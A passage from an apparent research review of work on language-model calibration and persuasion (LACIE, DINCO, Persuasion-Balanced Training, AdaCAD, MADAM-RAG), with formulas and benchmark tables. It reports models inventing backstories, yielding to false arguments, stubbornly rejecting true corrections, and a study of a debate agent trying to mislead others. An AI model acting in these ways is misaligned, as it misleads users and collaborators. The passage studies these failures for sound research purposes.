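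The workers accepted 32 wrong answers from the untrained model and 17 from the trained one, a statistically significant drop of 47%. They accepted 31 right answers from the untrained model and 30 from the trained one, so the loss of recall seen with the simulated listener did not appear with people. This is encouraging, but five people and fewer than 80 answers per model are a small sample for judging users in general. The workers were also told that accepting a wrong answer was worse than rejecting a right one, and people in a hurry may be less careful.

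### Limits of LACIE, and overreliance

The model can support a correct answer with an invented backstory, and did so both before and after training. LACIE does not make these backstories true, though Stengel-Eskin and colleagues say that different training pairs could penalise them. The trained model can also be rude when it expresses high confidence. When asked for the month of the attack on Pearl Harbor, it answered correctly and added "Duh." The researchers acknowledge that users may find this off-putting, and that their ranking of outcomes won't suit applications where usability matters more than caution.

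The LACIE paper presents calibration as a remedy for overreliance on AI. It identifies the immediate danger as people automatically accepting wrong outputs, and warns that they may also shirk responsibility for high-stakes decisions and gradually lose the ability to make them as AI systems take over. It argues that developers should train systems to adapt their expressions of confidence to the listener. LACIE is only a first step towards this, because it trains against a single simulated listener. The choice of listener also affects the results. With Llama3-8B as the listener, the AUROC of the Mistral base model rose only to 0.65, though its ECE fell to 0.06.

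### DINCO: would the model believe anything?

LACIE needs access to a model's weights, which users of commercial systems rarely have. They can still ask the model how confident it is. This verbalized confidence may be a stated percentage or the model's probability of answering "yes" when asked if an answer is correct.

Verbalized confidence tends to be too high and to cluster at the top of the scale. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) report that Qwen3-8B, an 8-billion-parameter model, gave maximum confidence to so many of its wrong answers on TriviaQA that even the strictest usable cut-off would accept 24% of them.

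Victor Wang and Stengel-Eskin attribute much of this to suggestibility, a model's tendency to accept whatever claim it sees on a subject it knows little about. For example, a model that knows nothing about the actor Kang Ji-hwan may give 60% confidence to the claim that he was born in 1980 and, in a separate prompt, 60% to the claim that he was born in 1990. The claims can't both be true, so credences that add up to 120% are incoherent. Each credence may still make some sense by itself, since someone raising a claim could count as weak evidence for it.

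To test this explanation, they had Qwen3-8B produce ten candidate answers to each of 1,000 trivia questions and rate its confidence in each answer separately, then added up the ten confidences. If the model had low confidence in every candidate when it didn't know the answer, the total would be lower on questions it got wrong. If it was firmly confident in a particular wrong answer, the totals would be similar for right and wrong answers. If it was suggestible, the total would be higher on questions it got wrong. They found this last pattern on average, although some of the totals for wrong answers were close to zero. GPT-4.1 showed the same pattern on SimpleQA, a harder set of factual questions.

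### From stated confidence to a corrected score

DINCO, short for Distractor-Normalized Coherence, turns this observation into a correction. It assumes that a model's stated confidence in a claim is its underlying confidence multiplied by a bias β, and that β is about the same for all rival answers to a question. If the underlying confidences are coherent and the rivals cover every possibility, they add up to 1, so the stated confidences add up to β. Dividing by that total removes the bias. For a main answer *c*₀ with stated confidence *f*(*c*₀) and a set of rivals, or distractors, *D*, the normalized confidence is

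$$f_{\mathrm{norm}}(c_0) = \frac{f(c_0)}{\beta}, \qquad \beta = \max\Bigl(1,\; f(c_0) + \sum_{c \in D} w_c\, f(c)\Bigr)$$

The model generates the distractors itself, usually by searching for its most probable alternative answers. It rates each one in a separate prompt, because a model given them all together could use arithmetic to make the numbers add up. The weight *w* reduces the influence of a distractor that repeats another or doesn't contradict the main answer. A small separate language model supplies these weights by classifying whether one sentence implies or contradicts another. If the total is below 1, the list may have missed the answer the model would rate most likely, and DINCO leaves the stated confidence unchanged.

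The final score also uses self-consistency, which samples several answers to the same question and takes the share that match the main one. Stengel-Eskin had already co-authored a paper on this technique, *Soft Self-Consistency Improves Language Model Agents* (2024). His website describes the resulting method as more effective and efficient for language-model agents.

Self-consistency and normalized confidence measure different things. The answer Qwen3-8B was most likely to generate and the one it rated highest agreed on only 592 of 1,000 questions. DINCO averages the two scores:

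$$f_{\mathrm{DINCO}} = \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\mathrm{SC}} + \tfrac{1}{2} f_{\mathrm{norm}}$$

Suppose a model gives three rival birth years a confidence of 0.6 each. The total is 1.8, so the normalized confidence in each is 0.6/1.8, or 0.33. If 3 of 10 sampled answers give the main year, self-consistency is 0.30, and the DINCO score is 0.32, about half the model's stated confidence.

The correction can be large. When asked what Carla kept in her cello case in the film *The Living Daylights*, Qwen3-8B answered "A gun" with confidence 1.00. But it also gave 1.00 to a bomb and to a stash of drugs, and 0.82 to a jar of spiders. Dividing by the weighted total of 5.91 reduced the normalized confidence in the gun to 0.17. The official answer is a machine gun, so the model was arguably right, but a low score is still reasonable if the model was guessing.

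### How well DINCO works

Wang and Stengel-Eskin compared DINCO with other methods that need no training. One of these, sequence probability, is the probability the model assigns to the text of its answer. It works mainly for short answers, so they did not use it for the third task, in which models wrote biographies and the researchers scored each claim separately. The table gives the ECE for each method.

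| Task and model | Verbalized confidence | Sequence probability | Self-consistency | DINCO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-8B | 0.240 | 0.149 | 0.236 | 0.097 |
| TriviaQA, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.387 | 0.104 | 0.233 | 0.177 |
| TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.189 | 0.243 | 0.065 | 0.044 |
| TriviaQA, Gemma-3-4B | 0.300 | 0.252 | 0.303 | 0.121 |
| SimpleQA, GPT-4.1 | 0.547 | 0.263 | 0.220 | 0.089 |
| SimpleQA, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.409 | 0.098 | 0.170 | 0.088 |
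| Biographies, Qwen3-8B | 0.433 | – | 0.162 | 0.076 |
| Biographies, Gemma-3-4B | 0.527 | – | 0.197 | 0.172 |

On average, DINCO's ECE was 0.077 lower than sequence probability's on TriviaQA and 0.092 lower on SimpleQA, and 0.055 lower than self-consistency's on biographies. These differences varied widely across models. Nearly all of the SimpleQA gain came from GPT-4.1, and on Qwen3-1.7B sequence probability did better than DINCO. Normalized confidence alone had an ECE of 0.084 on that model, and averaging it with an overconfident self-consistency score raised the ECE.

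DINCO made about ten calls to the model per question, five for distractors and five for self-consistency samples. On TriviaQA with Qwen3-8B, self-consistency did not match DINCO even with 100 samples. More samples only give a more precise estimate of how often the model repeats an answer, which doesn't help if the model keeps repeating a wrong one. DINCO needs 32% more computation than self-consistency with ten samples, because the model also has to rate each distractor, but self-consistency with 100 samples needs 7.6 times as much computation as DINCO.

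### Is the bias really equal?

Nobody can observe a model's underlying confidence, so the assumption of equal bias is hard to test directly, but some of Wang and Stengel-Eskin's published examples count against it. Qwen3-8B gave a confidence of 0.07 to the claim that the actress Kalki Koechlin played Chandni in *Chandni Chowk to China*, but 1.00 to the same claim with stray asterisks around it. A coherent underlying confidence would be the same for both versions, so the bias must have differed by a factor of about 14. The main claim, that she played Nandini, had a normalized confidence of 0.33. It would have been about 0.48 if both versions of the rival Chandni claim had scored 0.07.

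GPT-4.1 also gave odd confidences when asked how many years Mohamed Abdelaziz Djaït served as Mufti of Tunisia. It answered 17, while the correct answer is 3, and it gave 11 years a confidence of 0.90 and 12 years 0.22. If the bias affected both confidences equally, the model's underlying probability for 11 years would have to be about four times that for 12, which is hard to believe when its answer was 14 years off.

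The method can help even when the assumption doesn't hold exactly, and the improvements in ECE suggest that it is often close enough. The method helps least when the stated confidences carry almost no information. When GPT-4.1 had to state its confidence in the Djaït answers as a percentage, it gave seven of nine distractors 100%, so the normalized score mostly reflected the length of the list. In similar tests on SimpleQA, without access to the model's probabilities, DINCO had a lower ECE than self-consistency (0.161 against 0.220) but a much lower AUROC (0.605 against 0.750). Self-consistency alone would therefore be better for deciding which of GPT-4.1's answers to check.

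### Other tests and rival methods

*Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation* (2026) compares DINCO on four models with its own method, SECL, which adapts the model itself during use. SECL had a lower or equal ECE on all four, while DINCO had a higher AUROC on all four but used about ten times as much compute. On a Gemma model, DINCO's ECE was 0.408, worse than the 0.256 for plain verbalized confidence and far above the 0.121 that Wang and Stengel-Eskin reported for Gemma-3-4B on TriviaQA. The two studies used different set-ups, so the gap doesn't show that either result is wrong, but DINCO evidently can't be relied on with every model without checking.

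*CaliDist* (Jawad and Caragea, 2026) independently supports the idea of suggestibility. It adds misleading remarks to a prompt, such as a statement that Wikipedia gives a different answer, and measures how often the model changes its answer. Models were much less accurate on questions where they changed their answers easily. Adjusting confidence to account for this cut the average ECE from 23% to 7% across seven classification datasets, though the method needs some labelled examples to set its parameters.

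However, self-evaluation may be a poor starting point for some tasks. *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering* (2026) reports an average AUROC of 0.62 for methods that ask a model to judge its own answers about tables, and 0.81 for methods such as self-consistency that compare repeated answers. Half of a DINCO score comes from the model's judgment of its own answers. The problem may lie partly in how models report their confidence. *Verbal Confidence Saturation in 3-9B Open-Weight Instruction-Tuned LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that models represent calibration and verbalized confidence separately, so a model's stated confidence could leave out useful information it has about its accuracy.

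Another approach is to train the model itself to give better confidence estimates. In *Rewarding Doubt*, Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026) do this with reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards. Their reward is based on the logarithmic scoring rule. In its basic form, a model that gives confidence *p* receives log *p* if its answer is right and log(1 − *p*) if it is wrong. If the model is right 70% of the time, its average reward is −0.61 when it gives 0.7 and −0.76 when it gives 0.9. The average is highest when confidence matches accuracy. They report much better calibration, including on tasks the model had not seen in training.

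LACIE's ranking of outcomes rewards a model when a listener accepts its right answers and rejects its wrong ones, so a model that is right 70% of the time gains nothing from sounding exactly 70% sure. A scoring rule can reward that precision, but it applies only to the number a model states. It does not directly shape the tone and invented details around that number, which can also sway a listener.

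## When a model should change its answer: persuasion and conflicting evidence

LACIE and DINCO both deal with a single answer, but in a conversation the other party can object, and the model then has to keep its answer or change it. In *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024) distinguish negative persuasion, which would move a model from a right answer to a wrong one, from positive persuasion, which would do the reverse. They argue that developers should train models to resist the first and accept the second at the same time, because a model trained only to resist also learns to reject corrections.

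### Persuasion-Balanced Training

Their method, Persuasion-Balanced Training (PBT), takes its training examples from debates in which two models discuss a trivia question. At each turn, the researchers have the model reply in different roles and continue the conversation from each reply, which produces a tree of possible conversations. A turn's score depends on whether its own answer is right and on the scores of the turns that branch off from it.

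Suppose two models are asked which James Bond film was the last with a theme sung by Shirley Bassey. One correctly answers *Moonraker*, and the other answers *Goldfinger*. Each turn scores 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If the first model keeps its answer, its turn scores 1. If the second model then switches to *Moonraker* on one branch (1) and keeps *Goldfinger* on another (0), the total is 2. If the first model instead switches to *Goldfinger*, its turn scores 0, and if both models then keep that answer, the later turns add nothing.

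The two replies respond to the same message, so they can form a pair for DPO, with the higher-scoring one preferred. In this case, the model learns to resist. When the model that answered *Goldfinger* is given the argument for *Moonraker*, switching scores higher than refusing, so the model learns from that pair to accept. PBT uses equal numbers of resist and accept pairs. For comparison, the researchers also trained models on only one kind. The training data came from debates between models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, even when the model being trained had 70 billion.

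### Challenges and misinformation

On test data balanced between the two kinds of persuasion, Llama-3.1-70B was right 58.0% of the time before training. Its accuracy fell to 32.2% when it was trained only to resist persuasion and to 54.0% when it was trained only to accept it, but rose to 74.6% with PBT. Both one-sided versions did worse than no training, which is good evidence for the paper's main argument.

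Another test measures flipflopping, which means changing an answer merely because someone questions it. The model is asked "Are you sure?" without being given any reason for doubt. The untrained 70B model's accuracy fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after the question, while the PBT version's stayed at about 73%. A model that never changed an answer would also keep the same accuracy, so the result means little without the balanced test, where refusing every correction lowers the score.

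The limit on reply length may affect this test. Outside the misinformation test, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues capped replies at 80 tokens, which leaves little room to reconsider. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, challenged four small open models on multiple-choice questions and varied how much they could write before answering again. If a model starts with accuracy *a*, abandons a share *k* of its right answers and corrects a share *c* of its wrong ones, the challenge changes its accuracy by

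$$\Delta = (1-a)\,c - a\,k$$

With at most 96 tokens, Qwen3-4B abandoned 8.4% of its right answers and corrected 12.3% of its wrong ones, and its accuracy fell by 1.3 points. With 1,024 tokens, it abandoned 13.6% and corrected 43.2%. Since it started at 66% accuracy, it gained 5.7 points (0.34 × 0.432 − 0.66 × 0.136). A bare "Are you sure?" can therefore help a model that has enough tokens to reason, and a model that always keeps its answer misses that gain. The short limit probably doesn't explain all of the untrained Llama model's 33-point fall, since the largest loss Lee saw with short replies was 2.6 points. But Lee tested different models, none larger than 8 billion parameters.

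In the misinformation test, the other party argues for a false answer. After PBT, the 70B model adopted the false answer 22.7% of the time, down from 60.8%. Mistral-7B's average rate fell only from 44.0% to 41.8%. On the TruthfulQA part of the test, both smaller models became easier to mislead after PBT.

### Teams of models

Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also tested whether PBT helps models work together, by having a stronger and a weaker model discuss questions. Without PBT, whether the team performed like its stronger or its weaker member depended largely on which model answered first. With PBT, the order mattered much less, which makes the team more reliable, though mean accuracy on trivia rose only from 71.7% to about 74%. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that take several steps of everyday reasoning, PBT helped only in the order that had given worse results without it.

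Stengel-Eskin has co-authored several other papers on groups of models. MAGDi represents discussions between large models as graphs and uses the graphs to train one small model. MAgICoRe improves mathematical reasoning by having several agents repeatedly refine solutions, but only to hard problems. Symbolic-MoE combines 16 language models on one GPU. MAMM-Refine uses discussion between different models to improve generated text, and GTBench uses games to test models' strategic reasoning.

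These projects mostly assume that every member of the group is trying to get the answer right. *When collaboration fails* (2026) studies debates in which one member tries to mislead the rest, and reports that neither adding agents or rounds nor using simple defensive prompts reliably protects the group. Reasoning models may both help and endanger such a group. According to *Disagreements in Reasoning* (2025), they resist persuasion more than other models do, but become much more persuasive when they share their reasoning.

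### What makes a model switch

To find out what PBT models respond to, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues analysed the choices of the 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The model usually chose the answer to which it gave the higher probability, and its probabilities for the two competing answers predicted its choice with about 96% accuracy. How confident each message sounded, as measured by LACIE's listener, added little to the prediction.

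This policy is sensible when the model's probabilities are good, and it protects against a confident liar. It works badly when a correction is true but the model gives it a low probability. Suppose a user tells a model that a government fell last week. If the model's training ended a year ago, it may give the old prime minister's name a far higher probability than the new one's, and so reject the correction. To let people correct a model in these cases, developers would need something beyond PBT, such as a source that the model can check. Relying on plausibility might also explain the poor TruthfulQA results, because common misconceptions are falsehoods that sound plausible.

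Stengel-Eskin and colleagues warn that a model that resists persuasion can become stubborn. They also leave open whether a model believes the answers it gives. Their tests measure a model's answers after an argument, and it could concede a point in its answer without any lasting change in its confidence that the point is true.

### Later tests of pressure and correction

Tan, Chin and colleagues (2025), in *Persuasion Dynamics in LLMs*, extended this work to harder questions and longer arguments. Their test, DuET-PD, uses professional-level knowledge questions from MMLU-Pro and safety questions from SALAD-Bench. After its first answer, the model faces three turns of arguments, for a plausible wrong answer if it was right and for the right answer if it was wrong. Both kinds of message open by stating what the correct answer "actually" is, so the model has to judge the claim itself.

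GPT-4o's accuracy on the knowledge questions fell from 55.9% to 27.3% after three misleading turns, so it gave up about half of its right answers. It accepted 85% of true corrections. On safety questions, it kept most of its right answers but accepted only 26% of corrections. The 26% is based on only about 70 questions, the ones GPT-4o had initially answered wrong.

Llama-3.1-8B accepted nearly every correction on the knowledge questions, but also nearly every falsehood. It wasn't distinguishing good arguments from bad ones, although Tan and colleagues describe smaller models as more receptive. Across the seven open models, repeating the false answer overturned 76% of right answers, and arguments that cited evidence overturned 74%. On GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, arguments that cited evidence worked better, overturning 41% compared with 32% for repetition.

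The researchers then trained Llama-3.1-8B in two ways. One used only examples of resisting falsehoods. The other, Holistic DPO, added examples of accepting corrections, as PBT does.

| Llama-3.1-8B after three turns | Knowledge: corrections accepted | Knowledge: right answers abandoned | Safety: corrections accepted | Safety: right answers abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 98.7% | 96.7% | 71.7% | 94.2% |
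| Prompt asking for caution | 98.6% | 94.8% | 87.3% | 81.1% |
| Trained to resist only | 14.4% | 6.6% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Holistic DPO | 89.4% | 73.5% | 70.3% | 14.0% |

Resist-only training made the model refuse almost everything, which is independent evidence for balanced training. Balanced training worked well on safety questions, but on knowledge questions the model still abandoned nearly three quarters of its right answers. It had answered only 37% of the knowledge questions correctly before any argument began, so it may have lacked the knowledge to tell which side was right.

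These models are now old, but researchers still find the same two failures in 2026. *FIGS* (2026) put eight widely used models through ten-turn conversations with a simulated user who adapts the pressure to each model's replies. The models either yielded or, when told to put accuracy first, over-corrected. The benchmark is meant to distinguish yielding from empathy. For example, a model can acknowledge a user's anxiety about a performance review without agreeing to help falsify test data.

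Part of the problem may be the form of the conversation. In *Challenging the Evaluator* (2025), models often deferred to a user who contradicted them, yet frequently picked the right answer when they judged the same two responses side by side. They evidently had some of the knowledge needed to resist. PBT's analysis suggests that training can get a model to use such knowledge during the conversation.

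Newer methods are designed to separate social pressure from evidence. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) splits the training reward into five parts, including one for resisting pressure and another for using the information provided, because a single overall reward doesn't distinguish caving in from ignoring evidence. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) requires no training. It uses the model's own judgments to identify which words in the prompt are pressure and which are relevant information, then makes the model attend less to the pressure and more to the information. Averaged over five models, this reduced pressure-following by 18.8 percentage points and increased updating on relevant information by 5.5 points relative to the strongest rival method.

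Adjusting a model internally does not always make it keep right answers while still correcting wrong ones. When Lee changed Qwen3-4B's internal activations to stop it from abandoning right answers, it also stopped correcting nearly all of its wrong ones. The model was not allowed to reason first in that test, and Lee found that the two tendencies were no longer linked when models could reason before answering.

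### When a document contradicts the model's memory

New information often reaches a model as a document in its prompt. The document may contradict the model's parametric knowledge (what is stored in its weights), and models often still answer from those weights. An earlier technique, context-aware decoding (CAD), counters this by comparing each next token's probability with and without the document and boosting the tokens that the document makes more likely. CAD applies the boost equally strongly to every question, which makes answers worse when the document and the model already agree.

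Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2024), in *AdaCAD*, a paper Stengel-Eskin co-authored, set the boost according to the amount of conflict. They measure conflict by the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two probability distributions. If *p* is the distribution with the document, *q* the one without it and *m* their average, then

$$\alpha = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad \tilde p(y) \propto p(y)\left[\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\right]^{\alpha}$$

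KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far one distribution is from another. With logarithms to base 2, α is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. The method recalculates α for every token.

For example, a model might be asked how many times France has hosted the Summer Olympics, with only two possible answers. From memory, it gives "twice" a probability of 0.95 and "three times" 0.05. After reading an article about the 2024 Games, it gives them 0.52 and 0.48, so it would still answer "twice". The divergence between the two distributions is about 0.19, and the adjusted probability of "three times" is about 0.62, which is enough to change the answer. CAD with α fixed at 1 would raise that probability to 0.94.

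Wang and colleagues tested Llama3-70B on two sets of questions to compare cases with and without conflict. In one set, the document contains a substituted answer that contradicts the original. In the other, they edited the document to agree with the model's existing answer. In the table below, greedy decoding means always taking the most likely token without any adjustment.

| Decoding method | Accuracy with conflict | Accuracy without conflict | Overall |
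|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 51.6% | 88.2% | 69.9% |
| CAD | 79.6% | 64.0% | 71.8% |
| AdaCAD | 62.8% | 86.4% | 74.6% |

AdaCAD loses much of CAD's advantage under conflict but avoids most of its losses elsewhere. Its peak α per answer averaged 0.45 with conflict and 0.28 without, a modest difference in the intended direction. Across six question-answering datasets, AdaCAD raised Llama3-70B's average accuracy from 66.5% to 68.7%, while CAD lowered it to 55.8%. CAD did poorly partly because its setting was chosen for high-conflict data. When the researchers tuned that setting separately for each of five datasets on Llama3-8B, the gap between the two methods shrank to 3.4 points. AdaCAD also made summaries more faithful to their source, especially on topics that the source mentions only in passing.

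The method needs the model's token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. It also relies on the document being right. A larger conflict always moves the answer towards the document, and the test with substituted answers counts a model as correct when it repeats a false statement from the document. Following the document is appropriate when a user supplies a trusted report. With a page from the open web, it would make the model easier to mislead, which PBT is meant to prevent.

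### When documents contradict one another

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) systems, which search for documents before answering, often find sources that disagree. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence*, Wang, Prasad and colleagues (2025), including Stengel-Eskin, point out that the right response depends on why the sources disagree. A system asked when Michael Jordan was born may find 1963 for the basketball player and 1956 for the professor, and it should report both. If another page wrongly gives 1998 for the basketball player, the system should leave that date out.

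Their method, MADAM-RAG, gives each document to a separate copy of the model, which answers from that document alone. Another call to the model, the aggregator, compares the answers and writes a summary with its reasons. Each copy reads the summary and may defend or revise its answer. The debate ends after three rounds, or earlier if no copy changes its answer. Because each document has its own copy of the model, an answer that appears in only one source is more likely to be kept when three others support a different answer.

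The researchers tested the method on FaithEval, where some documents contain false information and only one answer is right, and on AmbigDocs, where a question has several right answers. They also built RAMDocs, a set of 500 questions that combines both problems and adds irrelevant documents. A RAMDocs question has on average 2.2 right answers and 5.5 documents, of which 1.7 are false or irrelevant. A response counts as correct only if it contains every right answer and no false one. The table compares MADAM-RAG with putting all the documents into one prompt.

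| Model | FaithEval | AmbigDocs | RAMDocs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3.3-70B | 27.3% → 43.1% | 54.2% → 58.2% | 32.6% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 38.5% → 57.7% | 41.2% → 52.7% | 20.6% → 26.4% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 21.0% → 38.5% | 51.5% → 63.0% | 25.0% → 28.0% |

GPT-4o-mini scored 31.0% on FaithEval with no documents, and it did worse when given all the documents at once. With Llama3.3-70B, the aggregator accounted for 19 points of accuracy on FaithEval and the extra rounds of debate for 5.3. The improvement is much smaller on RAMDocs, which is closest to an ordinary web search. The method can also take about 20 model calls to answer one question with five or six documents and three rounds of debate.

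To test the effect of more misinformation, Wang and colleagues took 200 questions with two right answers, each supported by one document, and added up to three documents supporting the same false answer. When the model read all the documents in one prompt, its accuracy fell by 46 points. MADAM-RAG was more accurate at every level of misinformation, but its accuracy also fell as false documents were added. Its agents receive only the text of their documents and a summary of the debate, so they have no independent way to tell when three pages repeating a claim are no more reliable than one.
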